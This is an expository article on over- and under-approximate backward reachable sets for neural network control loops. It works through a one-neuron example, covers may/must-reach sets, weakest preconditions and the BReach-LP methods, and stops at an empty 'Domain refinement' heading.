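# Over-approximate and under-approximate backward reachable sets, and what each certifies

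## Neural control loops, target sets and preimages

A backward reachable set is the set of states from which a controlled system reaches a given target after a specified number of steps. Engineers compute such sets to prove, before running a machine, that a drone will stay out of a no-fly zone, for example, or that a spacecraft will reach its docking port. When a neural network controls the system, finding the exact set usually takes too much computation, so methods return a larger or smaller set instead. Only the larger set can be used to prove that the system avoids a region, and only the smaller one to prove that it reaches a region.

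The systems in question are neural control loops, which much of the literature calls neural feedback loops or neural feedback systems. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, name aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among their uses. The machine under control is the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment; for a simple car model these are two coordinates, a heading and a speed. The controller is a trained network π that takes the state as input and computes a control u = π(x), such as a change of heading. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the plant turns the current state and the control into the next state, x' = p(x, u), and the network then computes a new control from x'. Putting the network's formula in place of u gives a single function, the closed-loop map F(x) = p(x, π(x)), which takes each state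 to its successor. (Disturbances such as wind can give one state several possible successors. Without them each state has exactly one.)

A physical plant moves continuously, so the time step is a modelling choice. Akinwande and colleagues convert their continuous test problems with the forward Euler rule, which sets the next state to the current state plus the step length times the rate of change. A proof about F then covers the plant's states at each step but not its motion between steps.

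The target set is the set of states that the analysis traces backward. It can be an unsafe set, which contains the states the system must avoid, such as all positions that overlap an obstacle, or a goal set, which contains the states the system should reach.

Forward analysis computes where a system can go from a given set of starting states, while backward analysis computes which states lead into a given target set. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) suggests choosing between them according to which set the user knows in advance and which one changes often. The choice can also decide whether a proof succeeds. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that passes above an obstacle from some starting positions and below it from others. A forward method that encloses all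 the robot's future positions in one convex set must include the space between the two routes, which contains the obstacle, so the proof fails even though no trajectory touches it. A backward method starts from the obstacle and finds that none of the states that lead to a collision are in the starting region, so the proof succeeds. Most work has still gone into forward analysis, and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to how badly the known backward techniques scale.

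### A loop with one neuron

A loop whose state is a single number is enough to show most of the difficulties. Let the plant be x' = x + u and the controller u = 1 − 2·ReLU(x), a network with one hidden neuron. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is among the most common components of neural networks: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), so positive numbers pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. For x ≥ 0 the control is 1 − 2x and the next state is 1 − x. For x < 0 the control is 1 and the next state is 1 + x. One formula covers both cases:

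F(x) = 1 − |x|.

The analysis has to hold for every state in the domain D = [−2, 2]. F maps every state in D to a value between −1 and 1, so the loop never leaves D.

Take the target [0, 0.5]. The preimage of a set under a function consists of all inputs that the function sends into the set. For a target T this means F⁻¹(T) = {x in D : F(x) in T}. The notation suggests an inverse function, but a preimage exists whether or not F has an inverse. Here a state belongs to the preimage when 0 ≤ 1 − |x| ≤ 0.5, which holds when |x| lies between 0.5 and 1. So

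F⁻¹([0, 0.5]) = [−1, −0.5] ∪ [0.5, 1],

and this is the exact backward reachable set for one step. A check on each side: at x = 0.75 the control is −0.5 and the next state 0.25; at x = −0.75 the control is 1 and the next state is again 0.25. Between the two pieces lies a gap. The state 0 goes to 1 and the state 0.2 goes to 0.8, both beyond the target. Any single interval that covers the whole preimage therefore covers the gap as well, and any single interval inside the preimage has to leave out one of the two pieces.

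The restriction to D matters more in realistic systems than it does here, because a target does not determine which earlier states are plausible. Rober and colleagues point out that a vehicle travelling fast enough could reach an obstacle from very far away, and only a limit on its speed excludes such states.

### Why the exact preimage is hard to compute

Everett and colleagues note that in classical control, a change of variables turns a forward analysis into a backward one. This does not work with a neural network in the loop, because the network's layers are generally not invertible. A ReLU output of zero could have come from zero or any negative input, so if a set contains zero, tracing it backward through the neuron gives a set that extends to minus infinity. In the one-neuron controller, for example, every state in [−2, 0] produces the control u = 1. An activation function without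 a flat part would not solve the problem, since the weight matrices between the activations may not be invertible either. A layer that computes x₁ + x₂, for instance, gives the same output for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022) found that a variety of trained networks were invertible, although nobody had designed them to be. These included the closed loop of an image-based system for taxiing aircraft. Invertibility made their backward computation 16 times faster for a learned model of an oscillator, but a method meant for arbitrary controllers cannot assume that the network is invertible.

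The preimage can be computed exactly by cutting the domain into pieces, each with a fixed set of active neurons (those with positive input). Within a piece, a ReLU network reduces to an affine function, a matrix product plus a constant. If the plant is affine too, the part of a flat-sided target's preimage that lies in that piece is also flat-sided, so linear inequalities describe it completely. The running example has two pieces, x < 0 and x ≥ 0, and each contributes one half of the preimage. Vincent and Schwager automate this for networks of any shape. Their algorithm starts in one piece, solves linear programs to find its faces, works out which neurons switch at each face, and uses this to move to the neighbouring pieces until it has covered the domain.

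The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces. A network with N neurons has 2^N conceivable patterns of active and inactive neurons, but most never occur. For a random network with two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, Vincent and Schwager count 166 pieces, against about a million conceivable patterns. They give N^n as a rough estimate of the number of pieces for a state with n variables. With 200 neurons, that makes 40,000 pieces for two state variables and 64 trillion for six. The aircraft taxiing loop has about 100,000 pieces.

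*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the largest possible number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in freshly initialized networks, the average number of pieces along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, and its experiments suggest that this also holds after training. The 2019 result agrees with the N^n estimate, which is linear for n = 1, but that estimate is still very large when the state has six or twelve variables.

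A general shortcut is unlikely. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that counting the pieces is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer. That makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose individual solutions are quick to check. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one piece is NP-hard. Computing a network's exact preimage is also #P-hard, which *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) gives as its reason for using approximations.

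### Supersets and subsets

In this field, an approximation of a preimage is a set proved either to contain the whole preimage (an over-approximation) or to lie inside it (an under-approximation). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, write the two as implications. If a state leads to the target, it is in the over-approximation, and if a state is in the under-approximation, it leads to the target.

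Every state outside an over-approximation therefore misses the target. In the running example, [−1, 1] is an over-approximation, so the state 1.5 certainly misses. The states 0.2 and 0.7 both lie inside it and remain undecided, although only 0.7 reaches the target. Every state inside an under-approximation reaches the target. The interval [0.5, 0.9] is an under-approximation, so the loop certainly reaches the target from 0.7. It also does so from −0.7, but we cannot conclude this from the interval. The interval [0.4, 0.9] is neither an under-approximation, since it contains 0.4, whose successor 0.6 lies outside the target, nor an over-approximation, since it leaves out −0.7.

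A method is sound if it never certifies anything false, even if it sometimes fails to certify what is true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since D is always an over-approximation and the empty set is always an under-approximation. Researchers therefore work on making the superset smaller or the subset larger. Some relax soundness instead. The method in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) may return a set that includes wrong points, provided that with confidence 1 − δ they fill at most a fraction ε of it. Such a set supports a statistical claim about its members as a whole but does not certify any particular state.

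### Linear bounds and mixed-integer encoding

To compute a sound set without listing every piece, a method needs a description of the network that a solver can handle. Linear bounds provide one by enclosing the network's output between two linear functions over a chosen region. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a general procedure for computing these bounds that many later methods use. It starts from the range [l, h] that each neuron's input z can take over the region. A ReLU neuron is already linear on this range if h ≤ 0, where it outputs zero, or if l ≥ 0, where it outputs z. Otherwise its graph has a kink, and two lines enclose it. The upper line is the chord h(z − l)/(h − l), and the lower line is αz, with any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN then works from the output layer back to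 the input and substitutes a line for each neuron, choosing the upper or lower one by the sign of the weight in front of it. In 2018, it could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

For the one-neuron controller over all of D, the range is [−2, 2] and the chord is x/2 + 1. With α = 1/2, the lower line is x/2. The negative weight −2 swaps the upper and lower lines, which gives −1 − x ≤ u ≤ 1 − x. Adding the plant's x bounds the closed-loop map by −1 ≤ F(x) ≤ 1. This bound is correct but almost useless, because it allows every state to land anywhere in [−1, 1]. Over [0.5, 1] alone, the neuron is always active and both lines equal the true control 1 − 2x. The looseness comes from kinks inside the region, so the usual remedy is to split the region.

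Mixed-integer encoding keeps the kink. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express y = ReLU(z) with four linear inequalities and one variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 0, then y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0 force y = 0, and y ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, then y ≤ z and y ≥ z force y = z, and y ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. The encoding is therefore exact. A mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, can then represent the network, a linear plant and the target together. For the running example, the remaining constraints are x' = x + 1 − 2y and 0 ≤ x' ≤ 0.5. Setting a = 0 leaves −1 ≤ x ≤ −0.5, and setting a = 1 leaves 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1, so each value of a yields one piece of the preimage. If a may also take values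 between 0 and 1, the constraints loosen to a triangle whose upper edge is the chord that CROWN uses.

In an exact mixed-integer encoding, every neuron with a kink inside the region adds a binary variable and can double the number of cases. Tjeng and colleagues still verified image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most neurons never switch within a small neighbourhood of one image. Control problems are harder because they involve wide regions of states, and an analysis over several steps at once needs a copy of the network for each step. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues tested forward analysis on twelve instances from a 2025 verification competition. Two solvers based on mixed-integer encoding supported only four of them, mainly because the encoding requires ReLU controllers. The paper's own method, which combines linear bounds with splitting across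 the whole loop, solved ten. The encoding is also exact only for the network. If the plant is nonlinear, Rober and colleagues first enclose its dynamics between piecewise-linear bounds, so the resulting set is again an approximation.

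## States that may reach a target and states that must

A disturbance can give a state several possible successors, some in the target and others outside it. Engineers represent wind, modelling errors and similar effects by a variable w, which the controller does not choose, and often specify only the set W of values that w can take. For instance, Schürmann, Klischat and colleagues assume in *Formal Safety Net Control Using Backward Reachability Analysis* that the disturbance stays within a closed and bounded set, and they assign no probabilities to its values.

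Let f(x, w) be the next state when the network controls the plant and the disturbance is w. The successors of x then form a set:

N(x) = {f(x, w) : w in W}.

For a target T, the may-reach set contains the states with at least one successor in T. The must-reach set contains the states whose successors all lie in T.

may(T) = {x : N(x) ∩ T ≠ ∅}

must(T) = {x : N(x) ⊆ T}

Akinwande and colleagues give both definitions in the FABRIC paper and extend them to any number of steps t by replacing N(x) with the set of states the loop can occupy exactly t steps after x.

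Without a disturbance, N(x) contains only F(x). A set with one element meets T exactly when it lies inside T, so may(T) and must(T) both equal the preimage F⁻¹(T).

Now add a disturbance of at most 0.1 to the running example, so that x' = 1 − |x| + w with |w| ≤ 0.1. The successors of x fill the interval from 0.9 − |x| to 1.1 − |x|. This interval lies inside the target [0, 0.5] if its lower end is at least 0 and its upper end at most 0.5, which means 0.6 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9. It meets the target if its upper end is at least 0 and its lower end at most 0.5, which means 0.4 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.1. So

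must([0, 0.5]) = [−0.9, −0.6] ∪ [0.6, 0.9],

may([0, 0.5]) = [−1.1, −0.4] ∪ [0.4, 1.1].

From 0.75, the loop lands between 0.15 and 0.35, which is inside the target whatever the disturbance. From 0.5, it lands between 0.4 and 0.6, so whether it reaches the target depends on the disturbance. From 1.1, it reaches the target only if w is exactly 0.1, but 1.1 still belongs to the may-reach set because membership doesn't depend on how likely that value of w is.

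The undisturbed preimage, 0.5 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, contains the must-reach set and lies inside the may-reach set. Fixing w at any value makes the loop an ordinary function with its own preimage. The same containments hold for each of these preimages, because the may-reach set is their union and the must-reach set is their intersection. For w = −0.1 the preimage is 0.4 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9, and for w = 0.1 it is 0.6 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.1. In this example, these two extremes are enough to determine both sets.

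A stronger disturbance increases the difference between the two sets. If |w| can be as large as d, the must-reach set is 0.5 + d ≤ |x| ≤ 1 − d. At d = 0.25 it contains only the points −0.75 and 0.75, and for larger d it is empty because the successors of any state spread over more than the width of the target. The may-reach set keeps growing with d, and at d = 0.5 the gap around 0 closes, leaving the single interval [−1.5, 1.5].

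Which set matters depends on whether the target is an obstacle or a goal. If [0, 0.5] is an obstacle, the state 0.5 is dangerous because some disturbances cause a collision, and a proof of avoidance has to show that the system stays out of all of may(T). If [0, 0.5] is a goal, 0.5 is an unreliable starting point because some disturbances make the system miss the goal, and a proof of arrival can rely only on states in must(T).

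The may-reach and must-reach sets are both exact. "May" and "must" describe what the disturbance can do, while "over-approximation" and "under-approximation" describe how a computed set relates to the true one. Either true set can be over-approximated or under-approximated. Akinwande and colleagues use "outer set" for an over-approximation of the may-reach set and "inner set" for an under-approximation of the must-reach set.

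The same two conditions appear in loops without any disturbance. When Rober and colleagues replace the network with upper and lower bounds on its control, the bounds allow a range of successors for each state. Their over-approximation contains the states for which some successor in that range lies in the target, and their under-approximation contains those for which every successor does. The slack in the bounds therefore acts like a disturbance. With the loose bound −1 ≤ F(x) ≤ 1 from the running example, the over-approximation is all of D and the under-approximation is empty.

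### The complement identity

Write Tᶜ for the complement of T, the set of all states outside it. A state must reach T exactly when it may not reach Tᶜ:

must(T) = (may(Tᶜ))ᶜ.

The identity must(T) = (may(Tᶜ))ᶜ follows from the definitions. A state x is in must(T) exactly when N(x) lies inside T. This is the same as N(x) having no element in Tᶜ, which is the condition for x to be outside may(Tᶜ). Replacing T with Tᶜ and taking complements gives may(T) = (must(Tᶜ))ᶜ.

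The example is consistent with the identity. The complement of [0, 0.5] consists of the negative numbers and the numbers above 0.5. A state has a negative successor if 0.9 − |x| < 0, or |x| > 0.9. It has a successor above 0.5 if 1.1 − |x| > 0.5, or |x| < 0.6. Removing the states that meet either condition leaves 0.6 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9, the must-reach set found above. For the companion identity, all successors miss the target if |x| > 1.1 or |x| < 0.4, and removing these states leaves 0.4 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.1.

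A method for computing one kind of set therefore also yields the other. Taking complements reverses inclusions, so the complement of a superset of may(Tᶜ) is a subset of must(T).

Every state needs at least one successor for "must" to keep its meaning, although the algebra holds without this condition. If N(x) is empty, it is a subset of every set, so the formula places x in must(T) for every target T, even though x leads nowhere. The definition could also require a successor, but then the identity would fail, because x would belong to neither must(T) nor may(Tᶜ). When every state has a successor, the two definitions agree and must(T) is a subset of may(T).

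The running example meets the condition, because the successors of any state in D form a non-empty interval between −1.1 and 1.1, well inside D. A model can violate the condition if an analyst carelessly cuts the domain down to [−0.5, 2] and discards all successors outside it. The state 2, whose successors lie between −1.1 and −0.9, then has none left, so the subset formula certifies that it reaches every target.

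### Letting the control vary

So far the network has set the control, but we can also ask whether any controller could bring the system to the target from a given state. The answer depends on the plant and the set U of admissible controls, not on the network. In the running example, the plant is x' = x + u, and over D the network's controls range from −3, at x = 2, to 1, at every x ≤ 0. We take U = [−3, 1] and, for now, assume no disturbance.

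The backreachable set contains the states in D from which some control in U leads to the target. The largest control adds 1, so x must be at least −1 to reach 0. The smallest subtracts 3, so x can be at most 3.5 to reach 0.5. Within D, the set is therefore [−1, 2]. It includes the state 0 because the control 0.2 would take the plant to 0.2, but the network applies 1 there and sends the plant to 1, past the target. At 2, a control of −1.8 would also reach the target, but the network applies −3, which overshoots to −1.

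The backprojection set contains the states from which this particular network leads to the target. Here it is the preimage [−1, −0.5] ∪ [0.5, 1], which is a third of the length of the backreachable set. If the network respects the control limits, its control is always admissible, so its backprojection set lies inside the backreachable set. Rober, Everett and How (2022) point out in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* that a network which always avoids an obstacle has an empty backprojection set for it. The obstacle's backreachable set will normally still contain many states, because a bad enough controller could steer into the obstacle.

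The backreachable set is still useful for analysing a fixed network, because it depends only on the plant and the control limits. Rober and colleagues enclose the set in a box, then bound the network over that box rather than over the whole domain. In the running example, this reduces the region from [−2, 2] to [−1, 2].

With a disturbance, the controllable set contains the states for which a single u in U puts x + u + w in the target for every w in W. If |w| ≤ 0.1, the control has to bring x + u into [0.1, 0.4], leaving a margin of 0.1 on each side. This is possible for x between −0.9 and 3.4, so within D the controllable set is [−0.9, 2]. It contains the must-reach set of any admissible network, so it limits what retraining can achieve. No network with these control limits can guarantee arrival from −0.95, but a different network could guarantee it from 0, where the present one fails.

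Schürmann and colleagues require somewhat more than membership in such a set. They look for a large set of initial states and a single control law that takes all of them to a given final set despite any disturbance, while keeping the state and control within their limits throughout.

When the target is an obstacle, the relevant states are instead those from which a collision is unavoidable, meaning that for every control, some disturbance drives the plant into the target. In the running example there are none, because controls spanning 4 units can always move the plant clear of a target 0.5 wide. If the control could only vary between −0.2 and 0.2, the set would be [0.1, 0.4]. This comes from widening the target by 0.1 on each side for the disturbance, then shrinking the result by 0.2 on each side for the control.

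*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) uses the same widening and shrinking in many dimensions, and its algorithms handle linear plants with well over a hundred state variables. The method relies on the available controls being the same at every state, so it does not apply to a fixed network, whose control depends on the state.

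The table lists the sets for the target [0, 0.5], with U = [−3, 1] and, where a disturbance acts, |w| ≤ 0.1.

| Set | Control | Disturbance | States in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backprojection | the network's | none | [−1, −0.5] ∪ [0.5, 1] |
| May-reach | the network's | at least one reaches T | [−1.1, −0.4] ∪ [0.4, 1.1] |
| Must-reach | the network's | all reach T | [−0.9, −0.6] ∪ [0.6, 0.9] |
| Backreachable | at least one | none | [−1, 2] |
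| Controllable | at least one | all reach T | [−0.9, 2] |
| Unavoidable | all | at least one reaches T | none |

### Maximal and minimal reachable sets

Names for these sets vary, and control theorists often call them maximal and minimal. Mitchell (2006), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, considers systems with a single input. The maximal backward set contains the states from which some value of the input leads to the target, and the minimal one contains the states from which every value does. The names refer to size, since the input makes the set as large as possible in the first case and as small as possible in the second.

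The meaning of Mitchell's maximal and minimal sets depends on whether the input is a disturbance or the control. If the input is a disturbance acting on a fixed controller, the maximal set is the may-reach set and the minimal set is the must-reach set. If the input is the control, the maximal set is the backreachable set, and the minimal set contains the states that cannot avoid the target.

Mitchell illustrates the last case with an object that moves right at speed 1 and can also move up or down at speeds up to 1. The target is a rectangle 4 units tall whose left face is at horizontal position 5. An object heading for the middle of that face must move 2 units vertically to avoid it, so the unavoidable states extend 2 units in front of the face. All objects that start between positions 0 and 2 can escape. If the rectangle is 8 units tall, the unavoidable states extend 4 units in front of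 it, back to position 1, and some of those objects can't escape.

Wetzlinger and Althoff treat control and disturbance as separate inputs. Their minimal set, meant for unsafe targets, contains the states from which, for every control, some disturbance leads to the target. Their maximal set, meant for goals, contains the states from which some control leads to the target under every disturbance. The names depend only on the control. If a fixed network supplies the control, only the condition on the disturbance remains, so "minimal" means may-reach and "maximal" means must-reach, the reverse of Mitchell's usage for a disturbance. In the running example, the maximal set would be 0.4 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.1 under Mitchell's convention and 0.6 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9 under Wetzlinger and Althoff's.

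Wetzlinger and Althoff found further conflicting definitions in earlier work, some of which differ in whether the control or the disturbance comes first. They therefore label their sets by the order of the quantifiers, using AE for "for all controls there exists a disturbance" and EA for "there exists a control for all disturbances".

Whether the control or the disturbance is chosen first can change the answer completely. If the target in the running example shrinks to [0.2, 0.3], no single control guarantees arrival from any state, because a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction spreads the successors over 0.2 units, twice the width of the target. A controller that could see the disturbance before acting could cancel it and reach the target from every state in [−0.7, 2]. Wetzlinger and Althoff choose the control first because a digital controller fixes its output at the start of a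 time step, while the disturbance can vary during the step.

The viability kernel of a region K is the set of states from which some control can keep the system inside K for a stated time. From any other state, the system leaves K within that time under every control. The viability kernel is therefore the complement of the unavoidable states for the target Kᶜ, by the same reasoning as in the complement identity.

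Papers on neural control loops also use these terms inconsistently. Akinwande and colleagues explain that earlier work used "backward reachable set" for the states that some admissible control can drive to the target, and "backprojection set" for the states that the network drives there. Their method does not need bounds on the admissible controls, so they drop the distinction and call the set for the fixed network a "backward reachable set". Zhang, Winn and colleagues, in *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, also have a network in the loop, but their plant takes a second, freely chosen control. Their "backward reachable set" contains the states from which some sequence of those free controls reaches the target, so it is a backreachable set.

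An author who writes about "safety" may mean either set, depending on what the target is. Schürmann and colleagues write that safety proofs call for under-approximations of backward sets. Their target is a safe final set in which the vehicle has to end up, so it serves as a goal. Rober and colleagues use over-approximations to prove safety because their target is the obstacle.

### Weakest preconditions in program logic

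Computer scientists have worked with the same pair of sets since the 1970s, when Edsger Dijkstra introduced weakest preconditions. The weakest precondition of a program is the set of starting states from which the program ends in a state that meets a given condition. If the program's text leaves some choices open, one starting state can have several outcomes. Verscht and Kaminski (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Hoare-Like Logics*, follow tradition in calling the precondition angelic if one suitable outcome is enough and demonic if all outcomes must be suitable.

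If one step of the loop is the program and the target T is the postcondition, then may(T) is the angelic weakest precondition and must(T) is the demonic one. These names fit goals better than obstacles, because when the target is an obstacle, the "angelic" disturbance is the one that causes the crash.

A program can also run forever, which roughly corresponds to a state without a successor. Dijkstra's standard demonic precondition excludes every state from which the program might fail to terminate. The weakest liberal precondition includes such states as long as every run that terminates ends in the target. This liberal version matches the plain formula N(x) ⊆ T, and Verscht and Kaminski pair it with the angelic weakest precondition in their form of the complement identity. The standard version pairs instead with an angelic precondition that also includes every state from which the program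 might run forever. If all programs terminate, the liberal and standard versions coincide, just as the two readings of "must" coincide when every state has a successor.

Because programs may not terminate, Verscht and Kaminski distinguish seven kinds of starting state, according to whether the program can end inside the target, end outside it or run forever. A loop in which every state has a successor has only three kinds: states whose successors all hit the target, states with mixed outcomes, and states whose successors all miss. In the disturbed example, their total lengths in D are 0.6, 0.8 and 2.6, respectively.

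*Total Outcome Logic* (2024) counts non-termination as an outcome. Its demonic precondition requires all outcomes to lie in the target, which excludes states from which the program might run forever. The liberal version also accepts non-termination. The same approach works for a control loop in which some states have no successor. If the model sends each of these states to an extra state that is labelled "outside the model" and is not in T, then every state has a successor and the complement identity holds under both readings of "must".

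## Over-approximation: proving that an unsafe set is avoided

To prove that a loop avoids an unsafe set T, an analyst computes a superset of the states that may lead to T and checks that the loop cannot start in it. Let S be the set of possible starting states. Let mayₜ(T) contain the states from which at least one sequence of disturbances puts the loop in T exactly t steps later, so that may₀(T) is T itself. For each t from 0 to k, let Oₜ be a superset of mayₜ(T). The avoidance certificate is the condition

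S ∩ Oₜ = ∅ for t = 0, 1, ..., k.

If this holds, no trajectory from S is in T at any step up to k. Suppose there were one that started at x in S and was in T at step t. Then x would belong to mayₜ(T), and therefore to Oₜ, but S and Oₜ have no state in common. (A superset computed over the domain D covers only trajectories that stay in D, as all of them do in the running example.)

In the running example, let [0, 0.5] be an obstacle and let the loop start somewhere in [1.2, 1.5]. The interval [−1, 1] contains every state that leads to the obstacle in one step. Neither this interval nor the obstacle overlaps [1.2, 1.5], so the loop is clear of the obstacle at steps 0 and 1. At step 2 the loop can reach the obstacle, since it goes from 1.5 to −0.5 and then to 0.5, the obstacle's edge. Any superset for t = 2 must therefore contain 1.5, so the certificate for k = 2 correctly fails.

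The supersets depend on the obstacle and the loop but not on S, so one computation serves for any number of starting sets.

### Reading an enclosure with "some successor"

An enclosure gives each state x a range E(x) that contains all its true successors, and usually other values too. To get a superset, collect the states for which some value in the range lies in the target:

O = {x in D : E(x) ∩ T ≠ ∅}.

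If the loop may reach T from x, then x has a true successor y in T. The range E(x) contains y, so it meets T, and x is in O. A loose enclosure can add extra states to O but can never remove one that belongs there, whether the slack comes from the bounds on the network, an approximate model of the plant or a disturbance. Drawing a box around O is also safe because it only adds states. If O is the target for the next step back, the result is again a superset, although the error can grow from step to step.

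Take the running example on the cell [−0.25, 1]. The neuron's input ranges from −0.25 to 1, so the chord is 0.8x + 0.2. With slope 0.8 for the lower line,

0.8x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.8x + 0.2.

Substituting these into x' = x + 1 − 2·ReLU(x) gives

0.6 − 0.6x ≤ x' ≤ 1 − 0.6x.

This range overlaps [0, 0.5] if its lower end is at most 0.5 and its upper end is at least 0. The lower end is at most 0.5 when x ≥ 1/6, and the upper end is positive on the whole cell, so the superset is [1/6, 1]. The exact set on this cell is [1/2, 1].

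Every state from −0.25 up to 1/6 now certainly misses the obstacle. A state inside the superset may or may not hit it. At 0.3 the enclosure allows successors from 0.42 to 0.82, some of which lie in the obstacle, but the true successor is 0.7, so 0.3 is a false alarm. At 0.75 the enclosure allows successors from 0.15 to 0.55, and the true successor, 0.25, is in the obstacle. In both cases the starting state is in the superset, so the proof fails. Telling the two cases apart requires a tighter bound or a simulation that hits the obstacle.

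In the worst case, a superset is correct but excludes no states. This happened earlier with slope 1/2 for the lower line, where the bound −1 ≤ x' ≤ 1 over D gave D itself. Slope 1 instead gives −1 ≤ x' ≤ 1 − x and the superset [−2, 1], while slope 0 gives −1 ≤ x' ≤ 1 + x and the superset [−1, 2]. Both supersets contain every state that leads to the obstacle, so their intersection, [−1, 1], does too.

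### The linear-programming method

In 2022, Rober and colleagues built BReach-LP on the "some successor" reading. The method applies to linear plants, x' = Ax + Bu + c, with a convex target and known control limits U. It goes back one time step in three stages.

1. Ignore the network and let u take any value in U. For each state variable, solve two linear programs, one for its smallest and one for its largest value among the states from which some such u leads to the target. The results form a box R around the backreachable set.
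2. Run CROWN over R to obtain two linear functions with πL(x) ≤ π(x) ≤ πU(x).
3. Solve two more linear programs per state variable, now with x restricted to R and u restricted to lie between πL(x) and πU(x). The new smallest and largest values form the box O.

In stage 3 the control is a free variable, so a state satisfies the constraints if any control between the two bounds leads to the target. This encodes the "some successor" condition. The network's own control always lies between the bounds, so every state from which the network reaches the target satisfies the constraints, and the box contains it.

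For the running example with U = [−3, 1], stage 1 gives R = [−1, 2]. In stage 2, the neuron's input ranges from −1 to 2, so the chord is (2x + 2)/3, and the lower line with slope 1 is x. The control then satisfies −4x/3 − 1/3 ≤ u ≤ 1 − 2x, and the next state lies between −(x + 1)/3 and 1 − x. Stage 3 requires 1 − x ≥ 0, which shrinks the box to [−1, 1]. This is the shortest interval that contains both pieces of the true preimage.

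Rober and colleagues tested the method on the robot that may pass on either side of an obstacle. Over nine steps, none of the supersets intersected the starting region, which proved that the robot avoids the obstacle at those steps. The computation took 2.35 seconds. A forward method took 0.5 seconds but could not certify that the robot avoids the obstacle.

They then retrained the network with a deliberate fault that steered the robot toward the obstacle from some positions. The supersets for five and six steps now overlapped the starting region, so the method correctly did not certify the controller as safe. Simulated trajectories confirmed the collision, reaching the obstacle after six seconds. The overlap alone did not prove that the controller was faulty, because loose bounds can produce an overlap even when the controller is safe.

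A superset can still show where to look for faults. In the longer journal version of this work, Rober and colleagues analysed a robot with nonlinear dynamics whose network outputs a speed and a heading. The robot started to the left of the obstacle, and the supersets certified it as safe. But the supersets also extended far to the right, although the designers had meant the controller to steer away from the obstacle everywhere. Simulations from states in the one-step superset confirmed that some of them led to a collision.

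The cause was that the designers had encoded the heading as an angle between 0 and 2π. To the right of the obstacle, the network outputs a heading near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. Both mean "right", but a ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between it must output π, which means "left" and would steer the robot into the obstacle. With angles from −π to π, the same flaw would have appeared to the left of the obstacle, where the robot starts.

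### Splitting the region and changing the shape

In BReach-LP, a superset can be too large because the linear bounds on the network are loose or because a box fits the true set badly. Splitting R into cells tightens the bounds. Cutting the running example's box [−1, 1] at −0.25 leaves the neuron inactive throughout the left cell, so the bounds there are exact and give [−1, −0.5]. The right cell gives [1/6, 1], as before. The union of the two intervals excludes 0, which the single interval could not do.

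Computation time depends mainly on the number of cells. A grid with five divisions per variable has 25 cells for two state variables and 15,625 for six. Rober and colleagues therefore replaced the grid with guided splitting in an improved algorithm, HyBReach-LP. It first samples states in R and draws a box around those that reach the target. It then splits the cells that extend farthest beyond this box. Splitting inside the box would gain nothing, because the final superset is also a box and must contain all the sampled states that reach the target. For a linearized quadrotor with six state variables, five divisions per variable was the coarsest grid that could prove safety, and it took 1,365 seconds. Guided splitting, limited to 750 cells, took 28 seconds on the same problem with the same solver improvements.

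The target can also be split. A state may reach a union of sets exactly when it may reach at least one of them, so the union of the supersets for the parts is a superset for the whole target. Splitting the target helps most over several steps. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) found in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* that splitting only the backreachable set left an error that adding cells could not remove, because the bounds for the steps nearer the target still had to hold over a whole box. Splitting the target too reduced the error by nearly a factor of ten for the same computation time.

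HyBReach-LP draws one box around all its cells at each step, which fills in any gap between them. For the running example, it would return [−1, 1] however finely it split the region. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, by Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), avoids this by using hybrid zonotopes, which are flat-sided sets whose descriptions include variables that can take only two values. With b such variables, a hybrid zonotope can represent a union of up to 2^b convex pieces, so a single one can hold both halves of the example's preimage and leave out the gap. The method represents a ReLU network exactly and encloses only the nonlinear plant, but the set's description grows with every neuron and every piece of the plant's enclosure.

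*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) instead keeps a collection of pieces, for networks whose activation functions are polynomials. Its algorithm bounds the network on each piece and discards the piece if the bounds show that it misses the target. If a piece is still undecided when the computation ends, the algorithm keeps only the states in it for which the bounds still allow arrival. In a test on a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, the certificate applies to a linearized model of the robot and its controller. Albool and Shoukry checked only by experiment how well this model matches the simulator. Any avoidance certificate has the same limitation, since it is a proof about the model.

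### Domain refinement

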